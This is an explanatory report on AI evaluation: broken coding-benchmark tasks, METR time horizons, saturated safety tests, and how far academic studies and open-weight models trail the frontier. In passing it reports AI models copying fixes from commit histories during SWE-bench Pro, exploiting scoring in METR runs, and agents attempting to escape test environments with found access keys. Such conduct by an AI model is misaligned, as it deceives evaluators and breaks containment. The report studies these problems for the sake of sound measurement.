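Faulty tasks, like those Epoch had to correct in FrontierMath, can lower the highest score a model could honestly reach to well below 100%. The leading models may then have no room left to improve at scores of 80% or less. OpenAI has published detailed audits of two widely used programming benchmarks, which make it possible to estimate the ceiling on each.

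### Two coding tests with broken tasks

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real open-source software. A model receives a description of a bug or requested feature, along with the code from before programmers addressed it. The model writes a change without seeing the tests, and it passes only if every test then succeeds. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

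By early 2026 the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI took the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail that was not in the description. In one task, for example, a tool had to read Python type hints, but the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked features missing from the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

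If all 82 problems reject correct work, an honest model can solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. That would put the best score less than three points below the ceiling. The ceiling is approximate because a model could guess a hidden function name and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Few of those can be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents and human engineers reviewed them separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were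 broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The ceiling is probably higher than the 70% left after subtracting the 30% of tasks that are broken, because some of those tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. These low-coverage tasks inflate scores but don't stop a good model from passing. The table shows the ceiling with and without them. Its last row comes from a commenter on the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

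| Benchmark and audit | Tasks counted as impossible | Highest honest score |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, OpenAI | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| Pro, agents' review, all broken tasks | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| Pro, agents' review, without low-coverage tasks | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Pro, engineers, all broken tasks | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Pro, engineers, without low-coverage tasks | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Pro, commenter's audit | 15% to 24% | 76% to 85% |

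Without the low-coverage tasks, OpenAI's two reviews almost agree, and the ceiling for Pro comes out at about 76%. It could be slightly lower because low-coverage tasks may also have other faults.

### How can a model score above the ceiling?

The best score on Pro, 80.3%, is above most of these ceilings. Either models earned credit on tasks they couldn't have solved honestly, or the auditors called too many tasks impossible.

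A model can earn such credit by memorising solutions, because the original fixes are public and may be in its training data. On Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the gain in the best score over the previous six months. Scores below the ceiling can therefore be inflated too. A model that scored 80% with the help of 31 such tasks would have solved only 369 of the 418 sound ones, or 88%.

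OpenAI also tested directly for memorisation by having GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. Separate models judged how much the answers revealed. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix for a task after receiving only its identifier. OpenAI gave examples instead of a rate, so the experiment shows that all three models had memorised some material, but not how much this raised their scores. The same method found fewer and milder cases on Pro.

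Pro offers better evidence that models copied answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

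That 14-point fall took the model from well above the estimated 76% ceiling to just below it. But tasks where it had retrieved the fix made up about 55 points of the original score, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without copying. Some of the 14 points may also have been lost because the model could no longer read ordinary documentation, which a human programmer would have used.

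Lucky passes are a weaker explanation for scores above the ceiling. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 random tasks, in which lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Lenient tests can raise a weak model's score towards the ceiling, but they can't raise any model's score above it, because the ceiling already counts every lenient task as passable. To exceed the ceiling by luck, a model has to guess details such as `get_annotation`, and it is unlikely to do that dozens of times.

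Finally, the estimated flaw rate may be too high. If only 15% of the tasks on Pro are unsolvable, which is the commenter's lower figure, the ceiling is 85%, above the score of 80.3%. The estimate may also be too low, because OpenAI's reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged and could have missed faults in the rest. This uncertainty is enough to account for 80.3%, but Cursor's experiment makes copying the more likely cause of scores in the high eighties.

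If the testers blocked copying, a score of 73% on Pro is good evidence that a model can complete most well-specified programming tasks of this type, and that it is much better at them than a model that scores 45%. A difference between 74% and 76% means very little. Removing the broken tasks and recalculating helps only partly. On Verified, OpenAI audited only problems that o3 tended to fail, so removing the broken ones would raise scores but leave any lenient tests among the other 362 problems.

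### A test suite that ran out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon has a different ceiling because too few of its tasks are hard enough for the best models to fail, even if the tasks themselves are sound. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated the horizon of o3, then among the leading models, at around 110 minutes.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then gets six runs at each task. Reviewers look for runs in which it gained points by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and they rescore some of these. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

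expected success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

The horizon here is the one for 50% success, and the slope determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve can be quite flat for recent models. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those values imply a slope of about 0.58, with expected success rates of 43% on eight-hour tasks and 33% on sixteen-hour tasks. Distinguishing this curve from one that crosses 50% at ten hours takes many long tasks, and METR had 14 of eight hours or more. Its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours. METR said it would be surprised by a true value above 20 hours, but it based this judgment on its wider experience with the model because the task suite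 couldn't establish an upper limit.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite and tested some of the same models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both sets of results, with 95% intervals in brackets here:

| | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) |
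| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The choice of tasks had a large effect. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, which made progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster. The new interval for Opus 4.5 is much narrower but still spans a factor of four. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so the January values are not final.

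Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent jump could be partly noise. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In that range, the suite can show that a model's horizon is long but gives little idea of its length.

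Two reanalyses from late 2026 suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed far more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, which would turn Opus 4.5's 320 minutes into roughly seven or eight hours. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but the analysis could not test whether it did.

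*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily outside that range. A model's time horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed the flat range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, at about 40, so the horizon probably exaggerates how much they improved in those years.

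METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

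Scores on tasks like these can still rise a lot, but people have to mark the work, which is slower than running a program. Markers can also disagree, so METR has exchanged uncertainty from the score ceiling for uncertainty from the marking.

### Ruling a dangerous capability out

Ceiling scores matter most in safety testing. Developers who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company usually hope to show that it couldn't. They can't let the model attempt either, so they use tasks that need the same skills and should be easier. If the model fails these despite good elicitation, it very probably can't do the real task. A score near the ceiling is much weaker evidence that it can, because the real task is harder.

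The table illustrates this with an imaginary biology test. Before the test, experts put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%. The figures are invented, apart from those in the last two columns, which are calculated from the rest using Bayes' rule.

| Situation | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after failing | Chance of danger after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
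| Hard enough test, good elicitation | 98% | 20% | 0.3% | 35% |
| Hard enough test, poor elicitation | 50% | 20% | 6.5% | 22% |
| Saturated test, good elicitation | 98% | 90% | 2.2% | 11% |

In the first case, failing the test reduces the chance of danger from 10% to 0.3%, which could justify a release. With poor elicitation, it falls only to 6.5%, because half of the dangerous models would have failed too. Nearly every model passes the saturated test, so a pass barely changes the experts' estimate of the danger, but it leaves them without a result that could rule the danger out. OpenAI reached this kind of conclusion in August, when it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra.

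Public cybersecurity tests had reached this point by the end of 2025, according to David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin. He calls them "totally saturated" and "useless" in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. With extra training and human expertise, his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so Slater has an interest in saying this, but other companies were also building replacement tests. In June 2026, the testing company Irregular released a benchmark that measures steps of a real attack, such as running code on someone else's machine or reaching a restricted network. Slater wants tests to record the effort and cost of an attack as well.

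More realistic tests carry their own risks. Slater described agents that tried to escape from the test environment using access keys they had found. Evidence from actual use can go further than a test and show that a model has a capability, rather than rule one out. For example, partners in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find real flaws in software, which showed that it could do so outside a test.

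For AI research, the danger is that models speed up the development of their successors too much for safety work to keep up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set its threshold at two years of progress in one year, and promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research that much. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and METR spent 11 weeks inside the company checking.

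METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, one basis was the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is somewhat short of the twofold threshold, but METR's range is too wide to rule out a factor of two.

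This approach doesn't rely on any one test of research skill, but an index built from benchmarks still needs tests that the newest internal models can fail. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence in the public report, including most of what METR found convincing, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

### Do easy tests exaggerate the danger?

Tests with clear instructions and automatic scoring may make AI look far more capable at real work than it is. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. In February, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours. METR itself says models do worse on messier tasks, and that their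 success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

The gap is real, but the comparison may overstate it. METR's human times come from people new to the task, while OpenAI may have estimated times for its own staff, who know the code. If so, a newcomer would need longer for the same work. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled from 23% between March and October, so low scores on real work may not last into the following year.

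Developers can still take precautions when a model reaches the ceiling of a safety test. In the imaginary biology test, a model that passed the saturated version had an 11% chance of being dangerous, hardly higher than before the test. But the developer has no test left that the model fails, and 11% may be too high for a release without safeguards.

Naam's objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and can often try again, so clean, automatically scored tests resemble the real activity fairly closely. Retrying has limits, though, since GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt. The objection is stronger for AI research, where choosing a good direction is part of the work and METR found the models weak. But METR concluded that most of the acceleration at Anthropic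 came from researchers using AI as an assistant, with humans still in control. Models that can't do research alone can therefore still bring a company close to its threshold.

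## How far behind the frontier are the models that studies test?

Most academic studies of language models test a system that was already behind the frontier when tested. The largest attempt to measure this gap covers 18,574 papers and puts the median at 10.45 ECI points, or about nine months of progress at the current rate. But this figure depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. In papers that state the test date, the median is only 3.52 points, or about three months.

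### An audit of 18,574 papers

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". They found 112,303 candidates and kept those that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a quantitative result. The study compares five fields (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning) and groups all other papers together.

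A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did most of the reading. It extracted the models tested, the field and whether the conclusion was about those models or AI in general from each title and abstract. It also read the full text of 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the total. If a paper tested several models, Gringras and Salahshoor counted the one with the highest ECI, which favours the paper. They then compared that model with the highest-scoring one publicly available on the evaluation date. They could do this for 12,668 papers.

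To check the extraction, the two authors independently coded papers from a sample of 450. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.76 for whether a conclusion was about AI in general and 0.68 for which model was the main one tested. Under their registered plan, they had to stop and revise the method if kappa for the second question was below 0.80. They instead applied the highest-ECI rule after the extraction, without a second round of human coding. This departure from the plan probably had little effect on the main result, because the median gap is 10.45 points using each paper's listed model closest to the frontier and 14.01 using the one furthest from it.

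Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways in which a study can fall short of the frontier:

- Time lag: the researchers tested a model that newer ones had overtaken.
- Tier lag: they tested a weaker member of a model family when a stronger one was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.
- Unreported configuration: they didn't say whether the model could reason at length, use tools or rely on other supporting software.

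### Ten points or three and a half?

Only 18.4% of the full texts gave an evaluation date. For all other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. About 94% of the papers behind the 10.45-point figure have a date estimated in this way. The result changes a lot with the assumed delay:

| Evaluation date | Median gap |
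|---|---|
| Publication day | 14.84 points |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 points |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 points |
| As stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 points |

In the first three rows, the few papers with a stated date keep it.

The 180-day assumption is probably too short for journal articles. It approximates the time from submission to publication, but researchers also need time before submission to analyse their results and write the paper. If the real delay was a year, the assumed test date is six months too late. At the current rate, the frontier rises about seven points in six months, which is the whole difference between 10.45 and 3.52. The assumption may be too long for preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, because some appear within weeks of the tests.

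The papers with stated dates may also be unusual. Researchers who record the date may be more careful and more likely to choose a recent model. An evaluation date appeared in 28% of the medical papers but only 5% of the coding papers. Papers with readable full texts also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and for much of that time the frontier was rising more slowly, so the same delay left a model fewer points behind. The figure of 3.52 could therefore be too low for the literature as a whole. Applying the 180-day assumption to these 746 papers would help to separate the two explanations. If their median rose to about 10 points, the assumption would be the main cause of the difference, whereas if it stayed near 3.5, the main cause would be selection.

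The gap on publication day is 14.84 points, or about 13 months of progress. Calculating it takes almost no guesswork about dates, and it is the more useful figure for someone who wants to know how dated a typical paper is when it appears. Uncertainty about evaluation dates affects the estimate of how much of that gap came from the choice of model and how much built up afterwards.

Papers varied widely around the median. In the main analysis, 17% tested the frontier model itself, while a quarter tested models more than 16.7 points behind it. The frontier includes models that may be too expensive for a large academic test. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned a second comparison with only affordable models, but they lacked the historical prices for it. Their significance test adds little, as they acknowledge, because a study can hardly test a model better than the best one available.

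### What did "ChatGPT" mean?

Many papers say only that they tested "ChatGPT", a product that has run on a series of models. In their main analysis, Gringras and Salahshoor treated every such mention as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That assumption is reasonable for a paper from 2023 but doubtful for one from 2025, when a ChatGPT user would normally have used a newer model.

They also tried interpreting "ChatGPT" differently before and after GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024, and counted papers that mention the paid Plus subscription as tests of GPT-4. This lowers the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01 points, so the treatment of "ChatGPT" affects the median less than the assumed evaluation date does.

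Unclear model labels matter more for the largest gaps. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the main model was recorded as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of them named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others listed "ChatGPT" without a version. Papers in this group had a median gap of about 29 points and made up almost half of the 10% of papers furthest from the frontier. Many of these extreme cases may therefore reflect poor labels rather than very old models.

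### Is the gap growing?

The gap widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). It still widened under every delay that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, though in one case by only 1.83 points a year.

The gap in points can grow even if researchers always test models the same number of months behind the frontier. For a model nine months behind, the gap was 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points when the frontier rose 6 points a year, before reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the same nine-month lag is a gap of 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 points.

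Any fixed delay produces the same proportional increase, a factor of 2.3. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models tested in papers with the frontier in the month of publication, and found that the average gap grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026, a factor of 2.9. Faster progress at the frontier could account for much of that growth. The fixed-delay calculation is only a rough guide, because the gap in early 2023 came mainly from a single jump, when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the best model.

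### Weaker siblings and missing settings

Tier lag is the gap between the tested model and a stronger model from the same family that was available at the time of testing and released within 90 days of the tested model. It applies to 4,014 papers and has a median of 12.63 points. Only papers where such a stronger model existed are counted, so the gap is always positive and only its size is informative.

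Even the size of the result depends on one pair of models. In 2,588 of these papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger sibling was GPT-4. The dataset puts their releases 90 days apart, but OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the 90-day limit. With that date, the median falls to 8.54 points. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median is zero. The result is good evidence that many researchers in 2023 and 2024 used GPT-3.5 when they could have used GPT-4, but weaker evidence of how studies choose between today's small and large models.

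The papers reported model settings poorly. Of the 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on, and the share in abstracts was 2.2%. Where applicable, 71.9% of full texts reported the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% reported tool use. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied to their model. Reporting may be better in leading journals, since an earlier check of 159 medical papers in such journals found that about half gave a query date. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI.

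They illustrate how these shortcomings could combine by taking Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applying nine downgrades, such as a weaker model, no tools and simpler prompts, which reduce it to 9.9%. Only three of the nine come from measured comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those also involved a change of model. They estimated the other six and multiplied all nine as if the effects were independent, so the example shows that a large combined effect is possible but not how large it usually is.

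Their measure of "compound failure" counts the papers that fall short in three ways at once:

- The tested model is at least 12 points behind the frontier, roughly one generation.
- The paper leaves out whether reasoning or tools were on, or uses only basic prompting when better supporting software existed.
- The abstract draws a conclusion about AI in general, and the study has no human or professional comparison.

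In fields where a human comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if meeting either half of the third condition is enough. Both figures depend partly on the assumed evaluation dates, which affect whether a model counts as 12 points behind.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that studies with negative conclusions about AI tend to test weaker models. The gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in those with positive ones, with an interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. The language model that classified the conclusions was slightly less accurate than they had required, which could hide a small effect. A large difference is still unlikely, so positive findings need the same check of model and date as negative ones.

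### From one model to "AI"

About 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of about the models tested. Coding by a language model gave a share of about 42%, but human coding showed that it missed roughly a quarter of such conclusions, so the authors corrected the estimate. Relying on only one of the two coders would have given 50.2% or 58.6%. In the human-coded sample, the share of papers with general conclusions rose from 42% for those published up to 2024 to 60% for those from 2025 and 2026.

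A general conclusion can be justified if researchers tested many different models, including the strongest ones. The audit doesn't separate such studies from those that generalise from one weak model, so the 52.5% is not an error rate.

A study from September 2026 falls somewhere in between. The University of Arizona's press release, *Study*, has a headline about "generative AI" giving in to misinformation and argument. According to Infobae's *Por qué extender el diálogo con un chatbot puede aumentar el riesgo* (2026), the researchers tested seven models from five companies: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. The selection was fairly broad, but all seven were at least a year and a half old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 on the ECI, was 36 points behind the leading model in September 2026.

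GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the models to repeat false claims after being given them several times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. The lead author, Marvin Slepian, said that the instability his team had found remained unsolved after three years of research. His team's results support that claim for the models it tested, but they can't show whether the models of late 2026 behave the same way.

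News reports often omit the names of the models tested. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives two examples from early 2026. An Oxford study, reported as showing that AI often gives wrong health advice, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. A study led by a Brown University researcher, which tested models including GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, concluded that AI therapy may breach ethical standards. By then, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2. Someone who read only the headlines would not know that the results came from older systems, though this does not make the results wrong.

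### Medicine

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the lag in time instead of capability. They collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, an index of medical research. They defined the lag as the time between the release of the newest model named in a study's title or abstract and the study's publication, so it includes the publication delay. They could calculate it for 5,775 records.

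The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters in mid-2026, or from about four months to 18. Part of this rise was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old at the start and no study could have tested an 18-month-old version. Bin Tareaf and his co-authors therefore estimated what the mean lag would have been if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, and found that it would have reached 10.92 quarters. By moving to newer models, researchers offset about 56% of the ageing that would otherwise have occurred.

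A model that is 18 months old is not necessarily 18 months behind the frontier. GPT-4 still had the highest ECI in February 2024, when it was 11 months old, while a small, cheap model can be well behind on the day it is released. But the medical study suggests that faster progress is not the only cause of the widening gap in *Frontier Lag*, since the tested models also became older.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses the AI system, are usually the strongest evidence in medicine, but they were also among the most dated. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for preprints. Both medians cover only part of the literature, because only 58 trials and 36% of preprints named a model in the title or abstract.

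Bin Tareaf and his co-authors attribute this to the choice of model, not to how long trials take. Among studies of model families that developers were still updating, trials had the same lag as other study designs. But 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The lag measure assigns each study the newest version of a model family available at publication. If a trial ran on an early GPT-4 and took two years to appear, the measure treats it as if it had used the last GPT-4 release before publication. This removes much of the delay that the comparison was meant to detect. The comparison also includes only 22 trials, half of which gave no version. In addition, the study puts "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, so a trial that used GPT-4o but mentioned only ChatGPT in its abstract would count as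 a test of a discontinued model. Even when a trial did use GPT-3.5, the model may have been current when it was chosen and become outdated while the trial was running.

Bin Tareaf and his co-authors recommend trials in which researchers can replace the model as newer ones appear. This would help whether the lag comes from the original choice of model or from the delay.

### How much does publication route matter?

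*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. One article appeared three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old.

Preprints avoid much of the publication delay, but the models they test can still be old. In three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest model tested was between 455 and 722 days old. Only seven of the 40 studies identified the exact model version they had tested, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

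Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of topics and was the only person who coded them, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so the figures describe only these 40 papers. As in the medical study, preprints among them usually tested newer models than slower forms of publication did.

Iacono also warns that age alone does not invalidate a finding. A 500-day-old study can still be the best evidence about the system it tested. Even a 20-day-old benchmark result can mislead when presented as a fact about AI in general. A study's age matters if its conclusion depends on the tested model being close to the frontier.

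### Which findings go out of date?

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings and repeated tests behind them on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in the effect's size by model release date and compared its size in September 2026 with the original. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

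By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had become stronger. The expired findings were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or missing facts in the middle of a long text. A 2023 study found that 55% of the citations from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations.

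Findings about preferences and judgment tended to last longer. Models used as graders still favour their own writing, and more strongly than before. Models have also become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers, and worse at producing random numbers. One finding that weakened but still held was the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to conclude that "B is A".

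The expired findings held for an average of about 16 months after publication, according to the Ukrainian site UA.News, which was relaying a report in *Nature*. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics problems about six weeks after researchers described the behavior, while a tendency to portray Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

These lifetimes may not apply to less famous findings. Developers have an incentive to fix a widely cited failure, and newer models may have seen the published prompts in training, so they could pass the original test while still having the underlying weakness. The study has also not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026) points out in a blog post on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, that months of review could have made its results stale as well.

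Queen and Zou tested only how models behave. Iacono's classification also covers how people react to models. Iacono proposes that findings about people and institutions usually go out of date more slowly than findings about model behavior, but nobody has validated the classification. The table combines the two sources.

| Type of claim | Example | How fast it ages | What can make it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
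| Limit of capability | Chatbots can't count the letters in a word | Often within a year or two, sometimes within weeks | A stronger model, better tools or more time to reason |
| Mechanism | Models prefer their own writing when they act as judges | Varies: some effects fade and others grow | A change in how developers train models |
| Effect on users | People get poor health advice because of how they ask | Probably slowly, but with little direct evidence | A change in the product or in people's habits |
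| Historical record | GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations in a 2023 test | It doesn't, if the original measurement was sound | Only an error in the original study |

One study can make several types of claim. The Oxford health study attributed most of the wrong advice to the way users asked their questions. Its accuracy figures for GPT-4o are weak evidence about a model from late 2026. People could easily still have trouble describing their symptoms, though a newer model might reduce the harm by asking better questions.

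A problem can also continue in practice after a finding about it no longer applies to the newest models. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fake citations in scientific papers have become more common since 2023. He thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones. For someone studying the harm AI causes today, tests of those older models may be more relevant than tests of the frontier.

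## How far behind are open-weight models?

The strongest open-weight models of 2026, which anyone can download and run, were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed models. Most of them came from Chinese companies. To measure the lag, researchers take an open model's score, find the first closed model to reach it, and count the time between the two releases. The estimate depends heavily on the test and on how researchers treat uncertainty in the scores.

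### A worked example

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 in data that Epoch AI published the following month. The first closed model to score at least that high was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was released on 18 November 2025. That is a lag of 153 days, or about five months.

That calculation treats the scores as exact, although Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch AI's own rule is more lenient. It counts an open model as level with a former leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of Epoch's refits of the index to resampled data. If Kimi K2.6 was level with Gemini 3 Pro by this rule, the lag is counted from the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, and shrinks to 130 days. If it was level with GPT-5.2 Pro too, the lag shrinks to 74 days, counted from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex in February.

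The lag also changes suddenly when a new open model appears. By exact scores, no open model had passed GPT-5 before 20 April, so the lag on 19 April was 255 days. Kimi K2.6 cut it to 153 days on 20 April, and it then grew by one day each day. Epoch AI therefore averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average was four months with the 5% rule and six months when the open model had to score higher.

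Over the same period, the leading closed model was 8 points ahead on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points, which fits the stricter figure better. Four months is a low estimate because it goes back only to roughly the last time Epoch couldn't rule out a tie.

These lags cover only closed models that an open model has already matched. Nobody can measure how long open developers will take to match the current leaders until they do. In April, Kimi K2.6 was still about two points short of Gemini 3 Pro, so people knew only that matching it would take longer than five months.

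### One open model, several lags

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only hacking skills and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

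| Test | Closed model at a similar level | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
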